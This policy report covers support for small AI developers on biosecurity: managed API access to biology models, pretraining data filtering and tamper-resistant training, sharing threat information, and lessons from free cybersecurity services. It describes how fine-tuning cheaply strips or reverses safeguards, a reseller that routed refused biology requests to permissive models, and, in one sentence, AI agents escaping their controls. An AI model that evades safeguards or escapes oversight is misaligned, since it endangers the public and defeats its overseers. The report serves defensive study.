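Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The report recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who control access to their specialised biology models. Users would reach the models through an API, so developers could watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place.

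The checks on users would depend on which of four risk levels a model falls into. Anyone could download a model at the lowest level. At the second, users would confirm an email address or phone number and show that they belong to a relevant institution or group. At the third, they would also pass a stricter identity check and give a reason for using the model. The fourth would require documents supporting a specific project. Developers who offered only API access could apply the checks for a lower level, because users would never have a copy of the model.

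Computing would be a modest part of the cost. At $3 an hour, one high-end chip running all year costs about $26,000, so hosting 30 models, each on its own chip, would cost about $800,000. Staff would also have to check users and keep the software working, which is difficult for a university laboratory where people leave every few years. A shared platform could do both jobs for many laboratories.

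Checks can also shut people out. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that checks tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer ones and those in poorer countries. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear losing funding over their research interests. Foreign users may also distrust a platform run by the US government. An independent host with published criteria and human reviewers would avoid some of these problems, though it would have to earn the trust that a known institution already has.

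A further objection is that researchers who accept free hosting could save money but hurt their chances of promotion. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by an academic who serves on promotion and tenure committees at the University of Virginia, says that these committees reward open code and open weights. It took years to persuade committees to value open software at all, and most would not yet give similar credit for a model with controlled access. The objection matters because universities produce most biology models.

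The same article raises the concern of the long-term cost of maintaining a hosted model, which a subsidy could cover. Funders could deal with part of the career problem by counting controlled access as open release when they judge grant applications. The platform could also give researchers figures on how many people use their models, to show promotion committees. Journals would have to cooperate too, because most require authors to make data and tools openly available. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could give peer reviewers full access to the code, data and weights, so they could check the work without a public release.

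## Supplying filtered training data and safeguards that survive modification

Free hosting helps only developers who are willing to keep their weights private. Many smaller developers publish theirs to attract users, collaborators or academic credit. Once the weights are public, the only safeguards left are those built into them, and the usual one, refusal training, is easy to remove.

In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several open-weight models in a 2026 study and found their abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. She says removing the models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors, but adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

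Developers can build stronger protection into the weights by filtering the training data or by using tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make the finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Filtering has the better record so far, but neither method is reliable enough to use alone.

### How data filtering works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of filtering for biology. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary web text and the others on filtered versions of it.

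The researchers first chose to remove proxy knowledge rather than real weapons information. Proxy knowledge is biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents as examples.

A language model then extracted keywords from those documents. The finished list had about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post about EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* study. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. About 92% of documents passed this way, and the matching takes very little computation and can run on ordinary processors.

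A keyword list can't distinguish a virology protocol from a news story about flu, so the researchers trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples to score the documents the list had caught. They removed those that scored above a threshold. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Removing everything the keyword list caught would take out 8.4% of the main training documents, while the classifier at its most lenient setting took out only 0.9%.

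Filtering leaves less text to train on, and much of what it removes is science. In some versions, the researchers therefore filled the gap with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They also repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion. Otherwise, a filtered model might have done worse simply because it had seen less text.

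Finally, they tested the models on the removed topics and on general ability:

| Training data | Removed topics, multiple choice | Removed topics, answers rated one at a time | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the removed topics, the filtered models scored about 25%, the same as guessing, when they had to rate each answer separately without comparing the options. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that may be test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test. The researchers had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but they probably did not catch every clue.

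The whole filtering process took 0.83% as many operations as training did, but it could add a larger share to the cost. It occupied 80 high-end chips for a day and a half, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour. That is about 13% of the roughly $65,000 that training the model would cost on the assumptions used earlier for the European threshold. The chips must have been idle for much of the filtering run, so a better-organised run would be cheaper.

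### Further training and documents in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics. After 10,000 steps (updates to the model's weights), the filtered models had improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, in several hundred steps or fewer.

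Further training on harmless text, in this case encyclopaedia articles, did not raise the filtered models' scores on the removed topics. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Filtering's durability helps small developers, who often adapt a model to legal documents or customer emails and could destroy a weaker safeguard without noticing.

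But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a 10,000-step run costs only about $50 in chip time and that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100. The second figure is less certain because the original runs did not fully reverse the filtering's effects.

Both figures also assume that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expected obtaining it to be the harder part. The research collection they used contains only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, yet making it, its test questions and some related material cost more than $200,000. Someone collecting actual dangerous text would need enough expertise to tell useful documents from useless ones. How much text they would need is unknown.

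Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract with its question. The filtered models did well, so they could still work with hazardous text they had never seen in training. Adding circuit breaking greatly reduced this ability. However, none of the safeguards, alone or together, withstood further training combined with supplied text.

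In 2025 the researchers played down this weakness, arguing that anyone who could find the right document could read it without a model's help. That argument was fair for chatbots, but it is weaker now that AI agents can search for documents, combine them and carry out long tasks. O'Brien (2026) has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and that he worries his paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable.

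### Evidence from other and larger language models

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that the model's score on hazardous questions fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. They call this a 33% reduction because filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. They did not test whether further training would reverse the effect.

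The Anthropic study is more useful as a lesson in choosing a filter. It compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. The best was a large model with a written policy. Running it on all the training data was too expensive, so the study tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Anyone supplying a filter to others should therefore train a small model on the filtered data and test it, because a good score on artificial documents may not show that the filter works on real training data.

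Filtering was also ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, according to a finding cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because companies rarely publish how much text they removed or how they chose it. The same review suggests that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic. Filtering also does little to stop general bad behaviour such as toxic language, which a model can produce without specialised knowledge.

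The largest models are the most worrying, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering had a bigger effect on larger models, but tested none with more than 1.8 billion parameters. No published study appears to have repeated the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on a much larger language model.

The closest example is a commercial model filtered for hacking rather than biology. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, but it still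 did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, and hacking may be harder to filter than biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Even so, Moonshot's decision suggests that a company can filter a very large model's training data and still consider the model worth releasing.

### Evo 2 and other biological models

Filtering training data is already the most common safeguard among the specialised biological models that have any safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

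The exclusion of data from Evo 2's training can be partly reversed. Maiwald and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a team including two of them, Maiwald and Oliver Crook, trained Evo 2 further on viral genomes and improved some of the abilities its developers had tried to prevent. Nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

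Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, avoided this problem in their 2026 study by training their own protein models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data. In one test, larger unfiltered models were much better than smaller ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models.

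The effect was uneven across viruses. On a test of predicting hidden parts of a protein, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss. On the mutation test, some other virus families showed almost no loss. A funder should therefore ask for results on the viruses that matter most rather than an average.

In the 650-million-parameter model, a narrow filter that removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) had more than 60% of the effect of a wider filter that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). The wider filter's advantage grew with model size. Because the wider filter also did almost no damage to performance on other proteins, a developer with no interest in viruses has little reason to choose the narrow one.

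Further training then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost less than $80 in chip time and took under 0.5% of the operations used to train it originally. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Most of the necessary protein data is public, though, so these models lack the protection that O'Brien and colleagues hoped the difficulty of collecting text would provide.

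At the sizes tested, filtering a protein model's training data limits people who use the model as downloaded, but not a determined person with some machine-learning skill. The tests measure how well a model predicts facts about viruses, not how much it would help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance. They found that models learned about a virus family mainly from that family's own data, which supports proposals to control access to newly produced pathogen data.

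### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training once looked like a more direct solution. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer simulates attempts to restore hazardous abilities and adjusts the model to make those attempts less effective. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, refusal training fails after a few steps of hostile training, while TAR lasts for hundreds.

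Later results for TAR were disappointing. O'Brien and colleagues did not use it as a comparison because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two studies in which it resisted further training poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. A small developer would lose customers because of this damage, whether or not anyone ever tried to misuse the model.

However, a developer can prepare only for the attacks it simulates. An attacker can train for longer or try a different method, and the developer cannot respond because it has already released the weights. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) investigates why such defences wear off under continued training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries to strengthen them by scaling up the simulated attacks. Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever build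 truly tamper-resistant safeguards.

AI agents make the problem harder. Removing a good safeguard used to take an engineer who understood model training. If an agent can do that work, the attacker mainly needs money for computing, and a defence that adds $50 to the bill provides very little protection.

A newer approach falls between filtering and tamper resistance. Developers train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a small group of its parameters, then delete those parameters before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can then produce two models, a complete version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. That would suit a public programme whose users include vetted researchers. Researchers have tried a version of the method on language models of up to 5 billion parameters, so it is too early to build a service around it.

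For now, a funder should treat tamper-resistant training as a research project. Filtering is ready to share, as long as nobody presents it as a complete safeguard.

### What a provider could publish

Filtering code is a public good, but other parts of the work would help an attacker, so a provider has to decide item by item what to publish.

| Item | Could a provider publish it? | Main consideration |
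|---|---|---|
| Filtering code and instructions | Yes | They need not contain hazardous text |
| Keyword list and trained classifier | Only to checked developers, if they cover real hazards | Someone could use them to search for dangerous documents |
| Filtered text collection | Usually | Its gaps may show what the provider removed |
| Filtered base model | Yes, after testing | The provider cannot recall it |
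| Unfiltered comparison model | Only if it is weaker than models already available | It still has the hazardous knowledge |
| Removed documents, or a list of them | No | They are a ready-made collection for restoring the knowledge |

O'Brien and colleagues published their code, models and much of their data, but withheld the documents they had filtered out. They also released the unfiltered model, because it was weaker than existing open-weight models of similar size. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, data and the code for further training.

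A working public programme could not be as open as *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI says it could be relatively transparent because the knowledge it filtered was only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A filter for the dangerous material itself would have a more revealing keyword list, and its labelled examples would be dangerous. The provider could keep both on its own computers and filter the text collections that developers send it, just as NIST runs private tests on other people's models.

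If a provider releases a filtered copy of a well-known public dataset, someone could compare it with the original to find the hazardous documents that were removed. The provider could make that comparison less informative by also removing a good deal of harmless text, or by combining several sources so that no single public dataset matches the result.

An English keyword list will miss hazardous material in Russian or Chinese, and a text filter will miss it in diagrams and videos. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists these among the unsolved problems. It also warns that developers may not discover a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, when the only remedy is to start again. A small company could not afford to do that, so the provider should test each new version of the filter on small models first.

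### Developers who adapt someone else's model

Filtering has to happen before a model's main training, so it doesn't help the many small developers who download a finished base model and adapt it. They never see the original training data, and most of them can't retrain the model from scratch.

These developers would benefit from access to a good base model trained on filtered data. They would get the protection without having to filter the data themselves, and it would probably survive ordinary adaptation, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' test with encyclopaedia articles. They could also describe the filtering to customers who wanted evidence of safety.

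A biotechnology company that trained the model further on virology papers could still restore the missing knowledge by accident. Giving the model a search tool could have a similar effect, because the model could read hazardous documents it found. Companies that make either change should repeat the biology tests on the finished product. The benchmarks and the basic fine-tuning test cost roughly $15,000 in total.

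Legitimate biologists would find the filtered model less useful. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host could give only trusted users access to a database of the restricted papers, which the filtered model can read and use. An open-weight developer cannot control access this way, so it would have to choose between a model that is less helpful in virology and one with weaker safeguards.

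The greatest difficulty is persuading developers to use the free model, because they choose a base model mainly for its performance. The *Deep Ignorance* models were not meant to compete on performance. *Deep Ignorance* stopped training at 550 billion tokens because that was enough to measure the effect of filtering, while the 15-person company in the earlier examples used 15 trillion. A safe base model that is much worse than the popular alternatives would mainly interest researchers.

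### Who would pay

Training a filtered model as good as the 15-person company's would cost a public body about $9 million: $5.6 million for computing, $3 million for a team of 15 for a year, and about $240,000 for filtering 15 trillion tokens, if the filtering were no more efficient than the run in *Deep Ignorance*. That is nearly as much as CAISI's $10 million appropriation for this year, and competitors would probably overtake the model within a year or two.

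Paying for a shared filter would help many more developers. Labelled examples might cost $200,000, roughly what the research collection cost, and six months of an engineer's time another $100,000. With $9 million, the same body could build the filter and pay for the computing that about 36 developers would need to run it on 15 trillion tokens each. Large companies would still train the base models at their own expense, and small developers who adapted those models would benefit without extra work.

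This plan depends on the large companies' cooperation. Companies that train models on this scale can easily afford $240,000, but they may worry that filtering will lower their benchmark scores, or they may never have had a reason to think about it. The *Deep Ignorance* results could reassure them about scores. Some already filter for other purposes, so adding a biology filter would be a small change for them. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing adult content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training.

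Governments can also encourage filtering because they own some of the computers used to train models. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, and O'Brien and colleagues used a public machine for part of their work and donated chips for another part. A government that gives developers free computing could require them to run the shared filter on their training data first. Small developers would be the most likely to accept, since they have the most to gain from free computing. The agency would need to exempt projects that have a good reason to study viruses and ask those developers to control access to the finished model instead.

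A company that receives help should publish which version of the filter it used, how much text it removed, and how the model performed before and after an attempt to restore the removed knowledge. Otherwise, companies could use "filtered" as a mere marketing term. A reader replying to O'Brien suggested that companies that advertise filtering tend to release inferior models anyway. O'Brien disagreed and cited Moonshot as filtering a model too capable to ignore, though he thought its results looked weak.

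### Whether one unfiltered rival cancels the gain

Filtering a model's training data does little to reduce the danger from a well-informed attacker if an unfiltered model is at least as good at biology. If five open-weight models are equally good and four of them are filtered, the attacker can download the fifth. Paskov and colleagues found 37 families of open-weight models released in 16 months, so an attacker has many alternatives.

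Filtering does more against people who are less careful or less capable. Some would use whichever model came with a product they already had, and might give up when it lacked the information they needed. This group may well include most of the people who would ever try to make a biological weapon, but those who give up easily are also the least likely to finish one, so not every filtered copy reduces risk.

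The gain is much larger when the filtered model is the best available. If a new open-weight model is six months ahead of the others in general ability and its developer filters it well, an attacker has to use older models until an unfiltered competitor catches up. During that delay of up to six months, other defences, such as screening of DNA orders, may improve. Moonshot gave a similar reason for its restrictions on hacking, saying it did not want to release open weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

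Closed models also limit the gain from these measures. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the best open-weight models about 15% behind closed ones in performance. An attacker who got past a hosted model's safeguards would not need an open model. Repeatedly bypassing those safeguards unnoticed is harder, because the host can watch for misuse and close the account.

A funder that mainly wants to prevent an attack should therefore concentrate on the few developers whose next open-weight model is likely to be the best in biology. Most of these will be large companies. The leading developers of specialised biological models are a different group that includes research institutes such as Arc, which may have more use for outside help. Smaller developers whose models are behind the leaders could still use a free filter as evidence that their releases add no new danger, but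 they could often show this more cheaply by comparing their models' biology scores with those of older models that anyone can download.

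## Sharing threat information with smaller developers

A developer can see misuse only on its own service. If a large company bans a user who wanted help with a dangerous virus, that user can move to a small company's model the same day, and the small company has no reason to be suspicious. Warning the small company takes little extra work, because the large company has already investigated. But the private channels for such warnings mostly leave out small developers or deal with other dangers.

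### What there is to share

| Information | Example | Use to a small company that hosts its model | Use to one that only publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of suspicious use | Many unrelated virologists behind one account | High, if the company monitors accounts | Low |
| Details of banned users | Email addresses, payment details, internet addresses | High for a few days | Almost none |
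| Safeguard weakness | A jailbreak that works on several models | High, if an engineer can fix it | Some, before release |
| Capability finding | A model and a biological tool are more dangerous together | High | High, before release |
| Incident report | What failed and how staff responded | Moderate, for planning | Moderate, for planning |

Details of banned users take the least skill to use because a short program can compare them with new sign-ups. Patterns of misuse stay useful longer, but someone has to judge whether an account fits them. Sharing known jailbreaks could save the most money. Successful testers needed an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak in an older Anthropic system, work that would cost about $2,700. A small developer could try 50 known jailbreaks on its own model in an afternoon, though many would probably fail because they were found on a different model.

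### Who is inside the existing channels

The most developed channel is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary and covers three subjects:

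- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as testing their safeguards against a shared jailbreak or creating training data to close a known gap. The definition of a threat would cover a user who evades a company's regional restrictions, but it less clearly covers someone who signs up normally and asks for help with a pathogen.

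According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged information including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements but has published no figures that outsiders could use to check. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum enforces it.

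The Frontier Model Forum at first limited its information-sharing agreement to member firms, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In 2023 the founders had limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, which they defined as more capable than the most advanced models then available. Few small developers could meet that condition. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", so a 15-person company with an ordinary model would not be among the first included. In May the Forum was still working on sharing with non-members.

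The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader channel, an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) modelled on those that other industries use for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, the testing centre now called CAISSI, and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said that talks were continuing and that he did not know when they would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA is also not part of the administration's new AI task force. The organisation that has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025 is separate from the government's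 proposed centre.

CAISSI has accepted voluntary incident reports since October 2026, under ten incident-handling practices that NIST published with two security agencies. The reports cover AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. According to the National Law Review, actions directed by an "adversarial source" are excluded, so the reports don't cover a person who uses a model to plan a biological attack. Developers who follow the practices send information to the government, but the practices appear to create no service that sends warnings back.

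NIST's planned community for managing AI incidents looks more promising. ExecutiveGov reports that it would include industry, universities and standards organisations, and MeriTalk reports that NIST may write guidance on harm from misuse as well as cyberattacks. Members would exchange lessons and help shape future guidance. This is useful but much slower than a warning about a live account, and NIST has set no deadlines.

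The government moved quickly to create a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, but nothing comparable exists for biology. A presidential order called for the clearinghouse in June 2026, and the White House announced it in July. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the clearinghouse includes developers of open-source models.

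Developers outside the Forum can read its public briefs and the threat reports that companies publish. Another company may also contact them directly about a case that affects their service. No channel appears to give small developers regular private warnings about biological misuse.

### From a blocked request to a public warning

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. The first case best shows what a warning could have achieved, because the people involved also used other companies' models.

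In May, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help vaccine research, but this project was planned for a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse.

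Anthropic banned the accounts that month, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified governments and "affected AI labs". The operator was back within days. The operator later changed the platform to send biology requests to other, more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude.

Suppose a small company hosted one of those permissive models. Anthropic could have told the company in May that a reseller was forwarding biology requests that Claude refused, and shared the internet addresses and account details it had found. The company could then have searched its records for matching accounts, reviewed their requests, and closed the accounts or applied stricter limits. If it kept no records of its users' requests, it could only have watched for new requests.

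The account details would have been most useful in the first few days, before the operator registered new identities, but the description of the scheme would have stayed useful all summer. A developer that Anthropic did not contact had to wait for the public report, which came 102 to 132 days after the block, depending on which day in May the block happened. Telling only the labs affected in May may also have missed labs whose models the operator started using later.

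American law would have limited what Anthropic could pass on. The Stored Communications Act stops many online services from voluntarily disclosing the contents of users' messages. One exception allows disclosure to a government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but a grant application would probably not qualify. The Act is less strict about account records such as email addresses, which a service can give to another company more freely than to the government. How the Act applies to conversations with an AI model is unsettled. A company covered by European privacy law would also need a legal basis for sharing personal details and could share only what was necessary.

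A different law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that exchange information about threats to computer systems. It might cover sharing information about the platform's false accounts, but probably not about the biology. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the law is due to expire in December 2026.

Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed its account of these cases. The company also has a commercial interest in stopping resellers. A private warning would be easier to verify than the public report, because the recipient could check it against its own records.

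### Obstacles and possible answers

Competition law makes companies wary of exchanging information with rivals, especially about customers. If several companies agreed to refuse the same customer, a court might treat it as an illegal boycott. To reduce this risk, the Forum limits which subjects companies can share information about and how they can use it. A sharing body could add a rule that each company decides for itself whether to ban someone. In 2014 American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. A similar statement about biological misuse would take the government little effort.

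The worry has some basis, because members already use the Forum to protect their business. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies exchange information there about competitors that train on their models' answers. They present this copying as a security problem, but it also takes customers from them. A small developer might reasonably hesitate to join a channel run by companies that could accuse it of copying. Biological warnings should therefore go through a separate channel, preferably with a neutral operator.

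Privacy is harder to protect in biology than in most fields, because a scientist's requests may contain unpublished research. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone at those institutions would mostly affect harmless users. Senders should therefore share descriptions of behaviour where they can, leave out the text of requests, and set a date for deleting personal details. Recipients should check an account themselves before closing it and let the user appeal.

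Small companies also have a legal reason to avoid receiving warnings. A user banned because of a false warning may sue, and if the company ignores a true one and someone is hurt, a plaintiff can show that it knew of the danger. Legislators could protect from liability any company that shares warnings in good faith, and any recipient that reviews a warning within a fixed time and records its decision. But Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new federal council for critical industries, such as health care, that drops the liability protection its predecessor offered.

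Fear of publicity makes companies slow to disclose. CNA reports that AI companies often revealed weeks or months late that agents had escaped their controls, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the escapes. Disclosure can also draw criticism. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's claims. An intermediary could remove the sender's name and keep a warning private until the investigation ends. Removing the name would protect the sender less when only one company could have seen the activity.

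The hardest problem is deciding whom to trust. A jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a developer, and a list of banned accounts shows an operator which of its identities have been discovered. Some of the developers that most need warnings are those American companies trust least. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which all publish open-weight models, of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. If these companies received no warnings, a user banned elsewhere could easily switch to their hosted services. They could still receive a description of the threat that doesn't reveal how Anthropic detected it.

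### General warnings for many, details for few

Tiered sharing gives each group only as much detail as it can use and protect. The chikungunya case might have worked like this:

| Recipients | What they would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose services the platform was using | Account details, internet addresses and a person to call | The same day |
| Registered developers | A description of the platform's behaviour and advice on searching for it | Within two days |
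| Everyone | A short warning that a reseller is forwarding refused biology requests | Within two weeks, once the first group has acted |

To register, a developer could show that it is a real company or institution, name a person to receive warnings, and agree to use the warnings only for safety. If each check took four hours, registering 200 developers would take 800 hours and cost about $80,000. To see account details, a developer would need stronger security and evidence that the case affects its service. Both conditions should be achievable for a small company, so that size alone does not keep it out.

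The operator would need perhaps two analysts and 500 hours of a biologist's time a year, which would cost about $450,000. The biologist would judge whether a warning explains too much about the dangerous work. The Forum is considering something similar to the middle tier. It wants to give organisations outside its membership tools that are too sensitive to publish, and has already used members' information to develop test data on biology requests that have both good and harmful uses.

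Too many warnings would be as useless to a small team as none. Handling twenty a month, at two hours each, would take a quarter of one employee's time. The operator should send only warnings that require action and begin each with the suggested action.

### When the developer cannot see its users

A warning about a particular user is little help to a developer that only publishes weights, since it has no accounts to search or close. Anthropic had a similar problem when it banned the account of a customer who had used Claude to help build a surveillance system in Mali. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

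The developer can still pass the warning to companies that host its model for others, since they have user accounts and may have records. It should collect security contacts at those companies in advance. If it requires people to identify themselves before downloading the weights, it can refuse anyone named in the warning, though someone else may already have posted a copy.

A smaller developer can also use the warning to improve its next release. If banned users keep asking for help with a particular kind of virus research, the developer can test whether its new model is better at that work than older open-weight models, and filter the training data or delay publication if it is. Warnings about techniques and capabilities are therefore much more useful to the developer than the names of banned users.

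Threat information about someone who is already running a downloaded model may be more useful to a DNA supplier than to the model's developer. The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that AI companies share threat information with suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A supplier can refuse an order no matter which model the customer used, but this only helps if the customer needs to buy DNA and the supplier screens its orders, which not all suppliers do.

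## Lessons from free public cybersecurity services

Governments and nonprofits have been giving small organisations free cybersecurity for more than twenty years. Some of these services became almost universal, while others closed or lost most of their users. Five of them are close enough to the biosecurity proposals to be worth comparing:

- Let's Encrypt issues free certificates, which websites need to encrypt their traffic.
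- CISA, the American cybersecurity agency (a separate body from NIST's AI testing centre), scans organisations' internet-facing systems for known flaws.
- Active Cyber Defence is a set of services from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.
- The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns American state and local governments about attacks.
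- The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives publicly disclosed software flaws standard identifiers, so that a scanner, a patch and a news report can all refer to the same flaw.

### Why small organisations signed up, or didn't have to

Before Let's Encrypt, a website owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and repeat both steps when it expired. Now a program on the web server requests the certificate, and the owner doesn't have to fill in an application. Let's Encrypt checks that the program controls the site, for example by asking it to put a particular file at a particular address. The program then installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. Many hosting companies run the program for all their customers, so a site owner may not need to know what a certificate is to have one.

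Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, and by late 2025 it was often issuing ten million a day, according to Willison (2025). It serves more than 700 million websites, according to Aas (2025), who heads ISRG, the nonprofit that runs it. Outside pressure also helped. From 2018, Google's Chrome browser labelled unencrypted pages "not secure", which gave site owners a reason to encrypt them.

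Services that wait for organisations to join have grown more slowly. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence*, a report on the programme's fifth year, describes how the agency opened Mail Check to charities and schools in 2021. Mail Check helps an organisation stop criminals from sending emails in its name. About 200 charities and 200 schools joined that year, out of more than 150,000 charities and 30,000 schools. The first year in those sectors is not a fair test of the service, but NCSC met the same reluctance in a later trial.

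For *Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (2025), NCSC asked companies that sell scanning tools to offer free or cheap trials. Twenty companies volunteered and NCSC chose ten products. Persuading 27 organisations to accept the free trials was harder. Several feared that scanning would disrupt their systems, and some needed approval from internal security or change boards. As NCSC points out, anyone can already scan an internet-connected system, with or without permission. A small AI developer has more reason to hesitate, because a tester may need its unreleased weights.

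The British agency has since found ways to protect people who never sign up. Its Share and Defend service, built with the telecoms company BT, sends lists of malicious websites to internet providers, which block the sites for their customers. Computer Weekly reports that the service blocked almost a billion early-stage attacks and attempts to reach dangerous sites within months of its launch. Another new service looks for vulnerable systems across the British internet and contacts owners who have not enrolled in anything, according to *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) by Netcraft, which runs the service for NCSC.

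### How much the services helped

Large counts of blocked attacks are weak evidence of benefit. In 2021 NCSC's Protective DNS, which stops public bodies' computers from connecting to known malicious addresses, blocked 160 million requests. But Flubot, a common piece of phone malware, tries to contact up to 25,000 addresses a month. NCSC acknowledges that a few infected phones could account for many of the blocked Flubot requests.

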